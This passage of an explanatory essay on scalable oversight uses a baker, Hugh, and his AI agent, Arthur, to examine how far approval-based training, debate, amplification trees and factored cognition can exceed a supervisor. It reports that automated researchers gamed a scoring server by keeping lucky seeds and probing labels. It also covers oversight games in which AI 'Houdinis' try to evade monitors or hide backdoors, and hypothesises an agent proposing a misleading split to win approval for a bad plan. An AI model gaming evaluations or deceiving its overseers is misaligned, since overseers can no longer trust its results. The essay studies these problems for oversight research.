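The figure may also be too high. Wen and colleagues hid the test labels but let the automated researchers submit predictions to a server as often as they liked, and the server returned a PGR each time. They acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a tuning set. They caught the automated researchers trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest, and changing single answers to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team disqualified entries that had bypassed the teacher on mathematics and coding tasks.

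The results on new datasets are better evidence. The researchers kept each method fixed and changed only its settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

Anthropic then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. In the shorter account, this is the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. We therefore don't know how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

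In the method the researchers tried on Sonnet 4, the extra ability comes from the student's own opinions. Before training the student, they ask for its opinion on each example in several wordings. They use the answers to estimate where the teacher's labels are unreliable, and give the student's opinion more weight there. On Sonnet 4, those opinions were too weak to correct much.

A method like this could get Arthur to submit Q while Hugh still thinks it is a bad plan. But the trainer would then be letting Arthur's judgment override Hugh's, and so would no longer be training on approval alone. Hugh's ratings can't show whether Arthur is right about the hospital or confidently wrong.

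If the trainer keeps to Hugh's ratings, the benefit may not last, because new ratings correct Arthur's helpful errors as well as its harmful ones. Arthur submits Q because it expects a high rating, Hugh reads Q and forecasts £3,000, and training corrects Arthur's expectation.

It is uncertain how much of the student's advantage over its supervisor would survive strong optimisation. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately the student predicted preferences, but did not train an agent to maximise those predictions. Their students had also been trained on a great deal of human text, which may have made human-level answers unusually easy to elicit. Knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to elicit.

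### Speed, consistency and search

Arthur can do better than Hugh without knowing anything Hugh doesn't. Suppose opening a shop takes twenty steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the job. Hugh gets each step right 95% of the time. He would notice his mistakes if he looked again, but he is busy, so he finishes without a mistake only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of the time. If Arthur learns from the ratings Hugh gives when he is rested, and gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it succeeds about 98% of the time. Arthur may also be faster, finishing in a minute what takes Hugh a weekend.

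Search helps in a similar way, as it did when Arthur drafted 500 plans overnight. It also explains the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues that Arthur does at least as well as Hugh if Hugh's approval correctly forecasts how things would go if he took over. As before, $\pi$ is Hugh's way of running the bakery and $v_\pi(s)$ is the total reward he can expect from situation $s$. Let $\pi'$ be Arthur's way of running it. Starting from $s_1$, Arthur collects rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and reaches situations $s_2, s_3, \dots$. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, the standard proof goes:

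$$v_\pi(s_1)\le\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+v_\pi(s_2)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+r_2+v_\pi(s_3)\big]\le\dots\le v_{\pi'}(s_1)$$

With each inequality, Arthur takes over one more decision from Hugh, which can't lower the expected total. Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as one step of improvement over the expert.

For example, Hugh repeats last week's baking order and earns £300 a day. He can tell what any proposed order would earn, but he doesn't have time to compare fifty of them every night. His agent, Arthur, does, and each night finds an order that earns £20 more without affecting later days. Over 300 working days, that adds up to £6,000, even though Hugh would have understood every one of Arthur's decisions.

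The theorem guarantees only that Arthur does no worse than Hugh, and one step of improvement can miss Q. Suppose Arthur decides in January whether to buy the oven and in February whether to sign the contract. Hugh would never sign the contract, so the oven is worth little if Hugh takes over after January, and Arthur doesn't buy it. But if the bakery already had the oven, Arthur would sign, because Hugh could then fill the order at a profit.

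The process then repeats, with Hugh predicting how much each situation is worth if Arthur takes over. If he predicts correctly, he must rate the oven highly, because Arthur would go on to sign the contract. This procedure is a standard algorithm called policy iteration. With a finite number of situations and actions, enough repetitions lead to the best possible policy.

So Hugh's performance doesn't set a fixed limit on Arthur's, as long as Hugh's forecasts stay correct. But with each repetition, Hugh has to forecast the results of behaviour less like his own. He actually fails at the first forecast that matters, because he doesn't see that the oven and the contract would pay off together.

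Under strong optimisation, Arthur is still faster and more consistent than Hugh, but also repeats Hugh's mistakes faster and more consistently. If Hugh overrates station cafés, he might open one, while Arthur might open fifty. Searching through more plans also makes it more likely that the highest-rated plan is an overrated one. Speed, consistency and more search don't move Q to the top of the list while Hugh still rates it low.

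Arthur could still end up with Q by luck. Farquhar and colleagues note that a short-sighted agent can do well in the long run if what looks good now happens to be good later. Hugh might approve the big oven because a dealer is selling it at half price, and find out a year later that the hospital needs bread. Approval training would give the purchase no credit for this later benefit. Arthur would learn from it only if Hugh learned from it first and rated the next such plan more highly.

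## How a tree of small judgments raises the ceiling

Arthur will submit Plan Q only if its rating rises above those of the other plans. A decomposition tree can improve the rating even if no one in the tree is a better judge than Hugh.

For Plan P, the small second shop, the question "How much would this plan earn a month?" goes to the root, the node at the top of the tree. The person at the root asks one helper about takings and another about costs. The first helper asks three more people how many customers would come each day (220), how much each would spend (£4), and how many days a month the shop would open (25), then multiplies their answers to get £22,000. The second helper asks about rent (£4,000), wages (£8,000) and everything else (£5,000), which add up to £17,000. The person at the root subtracts the costs from the takings and rates the plan at £5,000.

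The tree can rate any other proposed action in the same way, and Arthur learns from the root's answer as it would from Hugh's own rating.

This corrects Hugh's rating of the station café, because one person now has only the rent to consider. That person doesn't need to know anything about coffee or trains.

Plan Q is harder because the oven and the contract both look bad when judged alone. A chess sacrifice also looks bad without the moves that follow it, but in chess a tree can get the right answer.

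### A rook for an attack

Suppose Hugh is playing chess, and Arthur suggests giving up a rook, which is worth about five pawns. To keep the example small, the opponent has only two replies to each move, and Hugh then has two final moves. The numbers below give the value of the final positions in pawns, and higher is better for Hugh.

| Hugh's move | Opponent's reply | Values after Hugh's two final moves | Hugh would choose |
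|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rook | A | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| Keep the rook | B | 2 or 1 | 2 |
| Give up the rook | C | 9 or −5 | 9 |
| Give up the rook | D | 6 or −5 | 6 |

If Hugh counts the pieces after his first move, he is five pawns down, so he rejects the sacrifice. The tree needs seven nodes to do better. Four of them each pick the larger of Hugh's two final values, which gives 1, 2, 9 and 6. Two more nodes choose for the opponent, who wants the lower number, and get 1 if Hugh keeps the rook and 6 if he gives it up. The root then compares 1 with 6:

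$$\max\big(\min(\max(1,0),\max(2,1)),\ \min(\max(9,-5),\max(6,-5))\big)=\max(1,6)=6$$

Each person in the tree compared two numbers, and nobody worked out why the sacrifice was good. The person who chose 6 over −5 didn't know that Hugh had given up a rook on purpose. The person at the root knew that the sacrifice was worth 6, but not which attack made up for the lost rook. The tree still rated the move correctly, so an Arthur trained on its ratings would learn to play a move that every member of the tree might have rejected after counting material.

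This works because the rules of chess determine in advance how to combine the answers to the smaller questions. The players take turns and each picks the move that suits him, so it's clear at each step whether to take the larger or the smaller number. The example also assumes that no node makes a mistake and that the numbers at the bottom are right, although somebody has to estimate them if the game isn't over.

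### What a tree can decide in theory

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, some piece of evidence lets an algorithm confirm it in polynomial time. The problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip through all its points is in NP, because the trip is the evidence.

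*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes to compare ways of supervising an AI system. It replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that answers yes or no, and allows the AI unlimited computing power. In the table, $q$ is the question, $\exists$ means "there is", and $\forall$ means "for every".

| What the judge does | When the answer is yes | Class |
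|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | $H(q)$ | P |
| Checks a proposal | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Checks a proposal against every objection | $\exists x\,\forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Checks a long series of moves and countermoves | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \dots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

An Arthur that imitates Hugh is in the top row. An Arthur that submits plans for an unaided Hugh to approve is in the second row. It can find things Hugh couldn't have found, as long as Hugh can recognise them. The rook sacrifice has the form shown in the last row: there is a move such that, for every reply, a further move leaves Hugh well off. No single line of play proves this, because the opponent could have replied differently.

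PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that their method, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, can solve any problem in this class if both play perfectly. They also pointed out that PSPACE can be defined as the problems that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve, and that this definition matches a tree of helpers.

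For example, a tree could count all the prime numbers below $2^{100}$. The root splits the range in half, its helpers halve it again, and after 100 levels each node has a single number to test. Each parent node then only has to add its two helpers' counts, but the bottom level has about $10^{30}$ nodes.

PSPACE is probably much larger than NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger. The result also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that someone has chosen his procedure to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory, the limit can be the model's capacity and our ability to train it, rather than the supervision. So a judge with weak but reliable abilities need not impose a low approval ceiling if he has enough help and the problem splits up in a known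 way.

### Longer messages through pointers

The theoretical reach of a tree also depends on its depth and on the information its nodes can pass to each other. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) compares two versions of HCH, the unlimited tree of people consulting copies of themselves. In "weak HCH", people exchange ordinary messages, which must be short enough to read and write in polynomial time. In "strong HCH", messages can also contain pointers to stored text of any length. Instead of copying out ten years of accounts, Hugh can write "the accounts are in the third cabinet", and his helper can read one page.

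In his proofs, people act out the steps of a computer. In weak HCH, each person receives a snapshot of the computer's entire memory, carries out one step, and passes the new snapshot to the next person. This works for every problem in PSPACE, because the memory needed is small enough to fit in a message.

Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), removed the need for anyone to hold the whole memory. A person asked "What symbol is in this place after step one million?" can answer by asking helpers a few questions about step 999,999. The helpers ask about the step before, and so on back to the start. The questions stay short even when the calculation is extremely long, because a step number as large as $10^{30}$ has only 31 digits. Weak HCH can therefore solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. HCH permits the chain of questions to be exponentially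 deep, whereas Irving and colleagues' recursion has only polynomial depth.

With pointers, people can pass on a memory of any size by saying where it is. Each person reads and changes one place in it. Strong HCH can then solve every decidable problem, meaning any problem for which some program always finishes with the right answer, however long it takes.

Hubinger proves the EXP result for approval-based amplification too, but only by using the kind of rating that turns approval into imitation. The proof doesn't show how well a tree would rate a plan that nobody in it would have written.

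All these proofs assume a perfectly trained model. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* emphasises that a person who trusts the training could trust the answer but might not be able to verify it. A pointer also doesn't give anyone an overview, because each person still reads only a small part of what it points to.

### The cost of a full tree

Suppose a chess game lasts 80 turns, counting both players', and the player to move always has 35 legal moves. The full tree of possible games has $35^{80}$ final positions, or about $10^{123}$, so nobody could ever build it.

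Hugh's bakery tree would be smaller but still too large to use in practice. If everyone has twenty assistants, after ten levels the tree has about ten trillion people at the bottom. If each spent only one minute on their own question, rating a single plan would take about 19 million years of work.

Arthur can reduce the work by supplying part of the answer. After the queen sacrifice that forces mate in twelve moves, each side has eleven more moves to make, so a full check covers $35^{22}$ lines of play, or about $10^{34}$. If Arthur also says what Hugh should play in each position, the tree only has to branch on the opponent's replies. That leaves $35^{11}$ lines, or about $10^{17}$, which is still far too many for people to check.

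Debate reduces the work much further by having a second AI choose the opponent's replies. The two AIs play out one line of 22 moves, and a novice can see whether it ends in mate. Irving and colleagues argue that a single line between strong players is evidence about the whole tree, since a player with a better reply would have used it. Their central assumption is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and they say that only experiments can show where this is true. If the second AI misses the refutation of an unsound sacrifice, Hugh will approve the sacrifice.

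### Building the tree one level at a time

Christiano's solution was bootstrapping. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. He expected this to continue until technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limited the agent. Hugh's oversight can improve in the same way, because he consults Arthur when he rates Arthur's proposals.

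In chess, the model could begin by learning the value of positions one move from the end. A person with access to this model can then judge a position two moves from the end by trying each of the 35 possible moves and asking the model about the result. The model learns those values too, so the person can judge positions three moves from the end. After 80 rounds, the training has covered a game of 80 turns, and no judgment has needed more than 35 questions.

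Distillation makes this computationally feasible by replacing a whole level of helpers with one fast model in every round. But the model can train on only a tiny fraction of the positions, so it has to generalise to the rest. This will work only if the positions have enough in common for a network of manageable size to capture.

Christiano and colleagues call their version of this method iterated amplification. They compare it to the training of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won, but iterated amplification has no outside score, so the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the human splits the questions and combines the answers.

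Their 2018 experiments used two models. One of them, called $X$, learned to answer whole questions. The other, $H'$, learned to do only the human's part of the work, which was to choose subquestions and combine the answers. Four processes ran at once:

1. $H$, the human, answered some questions with the help of copies of $X$, and the researchers recorded each of his decisions.
2. $H'$ learned to predict those decisions.
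3. $H'$ took the human's place and answered many more questions, again with help from copies of $X$.
4. $X$ learned to give the resulting answers straight away.

One of the five tasks used a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and asked where an item ends up after, say, 40 applications of the rule. $H$, which was really a hand-written program, could look up the result of one application. To find the result of 40, it asked $X$ for the result of 20, and then asked where that item would end up after 20 more. At first, $X$ gave random answers, but $H$ could manage two or three applications without help. Once $X$ had learned these, $H$ could use them to work out four or more. In this simple setting, $X$ eventually learned to handle up to 63 applications, far more than $H$ could manage alone, without being given the right answer to any of the harder questions.

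The method for finding the shortest path through a network was stranger. To find the first step from $x$ to $y$, $H$ asked $X$ the same question. $H$ then got a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of $x$, and kept whichever seemed closer to $y$. As a plain recursion this would never end, because the question never gets smaller. It works in training because $X$ always gives an answer immediately, even if only a guess, and $H$ only has to improve on it slightly.

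On all five tasks, $X$ learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while the researchers had to consult $H$ only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task. Answering a question took between 3 and 10 calls to each model, no matter how deep the full tree would have been. In total, amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

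These numbers are encouraging about how many examples distillation needs, but the tasks were well suited to it. Every question could be split in a known way that always led to the right answer, and $H$ received correct answers to its simplest questions. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples.

They also had to make sure that training covered every kind of subquestion that could come up. For the bakery, this would mean training Arthur on rents, ovens and licences as well as on business plans.

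As a more realistic example, Christiano and colleagues describe how people might compare two designs for a city's public transport. Helpers could estimate construction costs, delays and the effects on different groups of passengers, and the person at the root would weigh these against each other. This involves value judgments, such as how much a shorter journey is worth, and they hope the model would learn these along with the facts. They didn't test this example.

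### When progress continues

Christiano and colleagues argue that the group doesn't need to be efficient, and that ten copies doing only 10% better than one would be enough. But the model must also keep enough of the improvement when it learns from the group. In the permutation task, $X$ was always less accurate than the group it was imitating.

Suppose ability is a single number, and that working as a group multiplies it by $g$. Distillation then retains a fraction $r$ of the group's ability. After $n$ rounds, the model's ability is

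$$A_n=(g\,r)^n A_0$$

where $A_0$ is its ability at the start. Progress continues only if $g\,r$ is greater than 1. With a 1.3-fold gain and 90% retained, each round multiplies ability by 1.17, and after ten rounds the model is about 4.8 times as able as it was. With 70% retained, each round multiplies it by 0.91, and after ten rounds it has only 39% of its original ability. The break-even point is about 77%. If the group's gain is only 10%, the model must retain more than about 91% to make any progress.

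If a model's ability shrank, a sensible trainer would train it for longer or go back to the previous model instead of letting the decline continue for ten rounds. As a safeguard of this kind, Christiano and colleagues made the tasks larger only once $X$ could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

With approval training instead of imitation, $r$ could exceed 1 if the model proposes answers that the group recognises as better than its own. But $r$ could also fall if those answers only look better.

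The gain is unlikely to stay the same from round to round either. Once a chess model evaluates every position correctly, another level of helpers adds nothing. In practice, the gain would probably shrink much earlier, as the questions become harder to split. A method that works for three rounds may therefore fail in the tenth, even if distillation is as good as before.

### How large a step an overseer can manage

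The essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* describes bootstrapping as central to both DeepMind's and Anthropic's plans for making very capable AI safe, and questions whether companies will spend the resources on it. If they do, they will have to decide how much more capable each new system can be than the one that oversees it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini" that is trying to get past it. They measured skill in Elo points, the system used to rank chess players. If the Guard has $E_G$ points and the Houdini $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

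$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A player who is 400 points ahead wins about ten times for every loss. Engels and colleagues gave each model one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They then compared these scores with the model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

They used the results to estimate how well a series of overseers would do. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that every step succeeds when the final system is 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, using the number of steps that makes this chance highest.

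| Game | The Guard's task | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to find the killer among them | Guard's | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guard's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for hidden behaviour in a program | Houdini's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Guard's | 9.4% |

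Debate has the highest percentage, but a judge tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The percentages also fall as the final system gets stronger.

Smaller steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over a system of equal general ability. Suppose a Guard would be 400 points ahead of a Houdini of the same general ability, and the final system is 400 points more able than the first Guard. If game skill rises point for point with general ability, covering that gap in a single step cancels the advantage, and the chance of success is 50%. With two steps of 200 points each, the Guard wins each step 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance falls slightly to 56%, because there are more chances to fail.

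If the Guard starts with no advantage, one step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting it into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance to 6%, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed. Engels and colleagues found more generally that when the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, though its chance of success is still poor.

The estimates extend straight lines beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested, and those models are now well behind the strongest systems. They also treat the steps as independent, although a Guard that was itself badly overseen might be more likely to let the next system through. The Houdinis tried to deceive because they were instructed to, so the percentages don't apply directly to an Arthur that honestly proposes plans Hugh can't understand.

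The Guards in these games also had no tree of helpers below them. If helpers gave the Guard in the 400-point example another 400 points of advantage, two steps would succeed 94% of the time instead of 58%. Engels and colleagues didn't measure how many points a team of helpers would add.

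## When the merit lies in how the pieces fit together

A tree could approve the rook sacrifice because the rules of chess determine how to combine the answers. Nobody has written such rules for bakeries, so whether a tree can recognise Plan Q depends on how the big oven and the hospital contract affect each other, and on whether anyone sees both.

Suppose the oven alone would add £2,000 a month to Hugh's profit, since it would stand idle half the day. The contract alone would add £1,000, from the part of the order that the present oven can fill. That makes £3,000, which is what Hugh forecast for Q. But Q would earn £9,000, so the other £6,000 comes from having both. If $x$ is 1 when Hugh buys the oven and 0 when he doesn't, and $y$ is 1 when he signs the contract and 0 when he doesn't, then in thousands of pounds

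$$V=2x+y+6xy$$

The last term is the merit of the whole. It is zero unless Hugh does both, so a helper who considers only the oven or only the contract can do the job perfectly and still miss that merit.

### Sums, pairs and larger groups

A similar formula fits any plan that consists of yes-or-no choices. With twenty choices, $x_1$ to $x_{20}$, the value is

$$V=c+\sum_i a_i x_i+\sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\,x_i x_j+\sum_{i<j<k} d_{ijk}\,x_i x_j x_k+\dots$$

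and the formula continues through larger groups up to one term for all twenty choices. There are 20 terms for single choices, 190 for pairs, 1,140 for triples, and about a million altogether ($2^{20}$, counting the constant $c$).

If only the terms for single choices matter, the total merit is the sum of the merits of the pieces. Each helper judges one piece and the root adds the answers, as it did with the rent and wages in Plan P.

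If a few interactions also matter, and someone knows which ones, the tree needs one more node for each. Plan Q, for example, needs a helper who reads the oven page and the contract page together. Plan P also had an interaction, since the takings came from multiplying customers, spending and opening days. It caused no trouble because everyone knows that formula.

Even if nobody knows which pairs matter, a tree can check them all. At ten minutes a pair, 190 pairs take about 32 hours of work, and 1,140 triples take 190 hours. Enough helpers could do either overnight. Checking every possible group would take about 20 years of work, and each extra piece would double that. So if the merit comes from many interactions within large groups of pieces, checking groups one by one soon becomes impractical, and the tree needs a better method.

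### Twenty switches

Sometimes a better method is easy to find. Suppose a machine has twenty switches and works only when an even number of them are on. Someone who sees nineteen switches has learned nothing about whether the machine works, because the last switch could make the number even or odd. Let $s_i$ be −1 if switch $i$ is on and +1 if it is off. Then

$$V=\frac{1+s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{20}}{2}$$

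is 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't. All twenty switches are in a single product, and flipping any of them changes the answer.

Twenty people can still settle the question by passing one word along a line. The first person says "odd" if her switch is on and "even" if it is off. Each person after her changes the word if his switch is on and repeats it if not. The twentieth person's word is the answer. Nobody sees more than one switch, and each message contains one bit of information.

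So a tree can sometimes check a property that nobody can see in any single piece, or even in nineteen pieces out of twenty. The difficulty depends on how much information has to pass between nodes (the width of the interface).

Suppose one helper has the first ten switches and sends a single message to another, who has the other ten and gives the verdict. The first helper can send the same message for two settings of his switches only if they lead to the same verdict whatever the other ten are. If the settings that can share a message form $m$ groups, the message needs at least $\log_2 m$ bits. His ten switches have 1,024 settings but only two groups, those with an even number on and those with an odd number on, so one bit is enough.

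The same applies to the oven page. It may contain forty facts, but the helper with the contract needs only two: when the oven is free and how many loaves it holds. The oven helper has to know to pass on these two, just as everyone in the line of switches has to know the rule. A helper who thinks the question is whether the oven is a bargain will report its price instead.

### A thousand calendar days

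How much the nodes must communicate also depends on which facts each one holds. Suppose Hugh has two departments, one for ovens and one for vans. Each has a calendar of the next 1,000 days and has marked the days it can't work. Hugh wants to know whether any day is marked on both calendars.

He could give each calendar to one node and have the oven node report to the van node. A summary such as "the ovens are out for 60 days" isn't enough, because the answer depends on which days they are. Any two different oven calendars disagree about at least one day. If the vans are out on only that day, the answer is yes for one oven calendar and no for the other, so the oven node can't send the same message for both. There are $2^{1000}$ possible calendars, so the message needs 1,000 bits, which amounts to sending the whole calendar.

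In the worst case, a conversation is no shorter. Each oven calendar has a matching van calendar that marks exactly the days the ovens are free, so the two never clash. If two of these pairs produced the same conversation, word for word, then swapping their van calendars would not change it, because neither node would receive a different message. But after the swap, at least one of the pairs has a clash, which the nodes would miss. Each of the $2^{1000}$ pairs therefore needs its own conversation, and that takes at least 1,000 bits.

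Computer scientists call this result the set-disjointness lower bound. The amount of communication has to grow in proportion to the number of days, and a version of the result holds even if the nodes can use randomness and make occasional mistakes.

If Hugh splits the question by day instead, each of 1,000 nodes receives the two marks for one day and reports whether both are there. With twenty helpers per person, 50 people collect these reports, and three more collect the answers from those 50 and report to Hugh. Nobody handles more than twenty answers, and each answer is one bit.

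Real calendars are usually easier than the worst case, since one sentence can describe a bakery that closes every Sunday, and a thousand bits is only a short email anyway. But a tree working on much larger questions can't rely on every node reading all the information another node has.

### Who chooses the cut

It is fairly obvious how to split the calendar question, because it asks about days. A business plan usually has one page per topic, but Plan Q is better split by time of day. One helper could ask what the oven and the bakers would be doing during the day, and another could ask the same about the night. The second helper would find an idle oven and a hospital that wants bread.

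But Hugh would probably think of splitting the question this way only if he already suspected that the time of day mattered, and that suspicion is most of the insight he was missing. If finding the right split requires understanding the whole plan, the approval ceiling returns at the root of the tree, where Hugh divides the question. However good the helpers are, together they can recognise only what his split lets them see.

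Hugh can also delegate some of this work. He could give each of 190 helpers a different pair of pages, ask whether the two affect each other, and then keep strongly connected pages together. This works if the connections are visible when two pages are read together. He could also try different groupings, but there are 524,287 ways to divide twenty pages into two groups, and none of them is a split by time of day, because that split cuts across every page.

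Arthur may already know the right cut. When it submits Plan Q, it can suggest comparing the hours when the oven is idle with the hours when the hospital wants its bread. One helper can check that in a few minutes, even if Hugh would never have thought to ask. So Hugh and his helpers need to recognise a useful cut, which is often easier than inventing one. But Hugh also has to judge whether the cut separates pieces that would cause trouble together, because Arthur could suggest a cut that hides the trouble if it wanted approval for a bad plan.

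Some questions have narrow interfaces but still force the helpers to work one after another. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that when a question needs a chain of $k$ facts divided among several agents, the number of steps and the amount of communication are both roughly proportional to $k$ in the worst case. For example, Hugh might ask for the opening hours of the warehouse that supplies the hospital's caterer. Somebody has to identify the caterer before anyone can look up its warehouse. Adding helpers lets the group store more facts but can't shorten this chain.

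### Nearly separate parts

Simple cuts may be common in the real world. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, looked for properties that physical, biological and social systems share. *Complex systems* (2011) adopts his definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact in complicated ways. Such a system is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction may still struggle to predict what it will do.

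Simon thought many such systems are "nearly decomposable". According to *Chapter 8*, a set of university course notes on his essay, this means the interactions among the subsystems are weak but not negligible. For example, a bakery's ovens and its accounts office affect each other, but the accountant rarely needs to know the oven temperature.

Weak interactions can still add up. Suppose a plan has twenty pieces, each worth £400 a month, for a total of £8,000, and each pair of pieces raises or lowers that total by £50. If the pair effects are good or bad at random, they mostly cancel, and typically shift the total by about £700. If all 190 are good, they add £9,500, which is more than the pieces themselves are worth. An agent that picks the best of thousands of plans is more likely than one that picks at random to choose a plan in which these small effects line up. So near-decomposability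 is less reassuring about an unusually good plan than about an ordinary one.

Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about $5\times10^{19}$ attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can tell when one dial is right without having set the others, so he needs only about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 altogether.

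Even without clicks, turning the handle once would show whether a combination Arthur proposed was right. But Hugh's tree has to rate the combination before anyone turns the handle, so it needs another way to work out whether the safe would open, such as studying a drawing of the lock.

The research organisation Ought called this kind of splitting "factored cognition" and studied how far it can go. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the term to mean solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people who mostly don't know the context. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts about the idea, proposed that a good subproblem has a short answer, counting only the parts that the rest of the work needs.

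His example was a chess position. Someone who studies it for an hour may learn dozens of things that don't fit into a brief summary. But someone who investigates a single bishop move may need to report only that the move is terrible, however much work it took to find out.

Harth compared this to writing a 900,000-line program, which is much more than three times as hard as writing a 300,000-line one because every part can affect every other part. But if three teams agree on short descriptions of how their parts connect, each team has only slightly more to think about than if its 300,000 lines were the whole program, because the descriptions hide the complexity of the rest.

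A reader objected that a long answer may be harmless if it is easy to combine with another, as when someone compares two long strings of digits position by position. Harth replied that one could instead cut the strings and give one helper the first half of the comparison and another the second. Hugh did the same when he split the calendars by day. Whether cutting the strings saves work depends on how hard it is to produce half a string without the other half.

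Harth acknowledged that real tasks seldom divide as cleanly as the one in his software example, and that finding where to divide them is part of the effort. He also wrote that people often don't know how to split up a topic until they have thought about it a lot, which is a problem for a root node that has only fifteen minutes.

### Leaving the meeting early

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that understanding doesn't work like a set of reports. He thinks of a mind as a huge number of small routines that stay inactive until something relevant triggers them. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because other routines override it when a file path or a menu makes it fail.

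Byrnes compared this to a meeting where someone says nothing for half an hour, then speaks up as soon as he hears a colleague suggest an idea that he tried last week and knows doesn't work. In factored cognition, he would have presented his report at the start and left before hearing the suggestion.

Suppose one of Hugh's assistants reads the council's rules to find out how long a licence takes. She correctly answers "eight weeks", and her work is finished. She also read that vans may not load on that street before six in the morning, but nobody asked about it. Another assistant then reports that the hospital wants its bread at five. The first assistant would immediately see that the bread can't be loaded in time, but she has already left.

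Someone in the tree could ask her again, or ask a new copy to read the same rules with the new fact in mind, but they would first have to realise that the question is worth asking. To be safe, Hugh could send each of twenty assistants' findings to the other nineteen, which takes 380 messages. Their replies may contain new findings that need another round, and soon he has recreated the meeting. Harth had reached similar conclusions about this difficulty but thought it might be solvable.

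Byrnes had seen the problem in engineering teams. He wrote that ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge. At his last job, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm. He expected replacing the ten people with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time to wreck the project.

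John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that ordinary companies are overwhelming evidence against relying on trees. Companies have a strong incentive to split up mental work cleanly, but often can't. He thinks coordination is scarce, and so are good interfaces between people who know different things. For example, a business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together.

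He called the post an uncharitable rant and said he didn't endorse all of it on reflection. He also accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets split up production well. But he objected that a general method for overseeing AI has to split up nearly every problem it is used on, and that a single subproblem people can't split could ruin the result.

Wei Dai doubted that intuitions about companies apply to HCH. Real employees have different interests, even if most of them are trying to help. They are also expensive, so companies have to limit how many people they hire to coordinate the others. In HCH, everyone is a copy of the same person and labour is free. Wei Dai pointed out that economists' theories of why firms exist assume that people have different interests, and that most of the inefficiencies in those theories disappear without this assumption.

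Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about twenty people who basically shared a goal. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating about what was safe. They then agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of their activities and pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, which removed most of the negotiation. A price is a very narrow interface, and it helped the housemates even though they had no conflict to resolve.

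Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH, but he wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough. The calendar example may give part of the answer. The two departments have the same goal, and the proof sets no limit on how long each can think, but they still have to exchange 1,000 bits. Shared goals and free labour don't reduce that number. Free labour does let a tree try far more ways of dividing the task than a company could afford, which helps if someone can tell which one worked.

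Rohin Shah of DeepMind gave another reason why a tree might do better than a company. If every node is the same model, that model has to learn a sophisticated way of coordinating only once, while a company has to teach it to every employee. Better coordination habits could help the licence assistant mention the loading rule without being asked, as long as they didn't make her report everything she had read.

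### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested how well people could work in small pieces. Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* is Ought's own account of the experiment. Programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes, then left the notes and code for someone who hadn't seen the problem. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could check.

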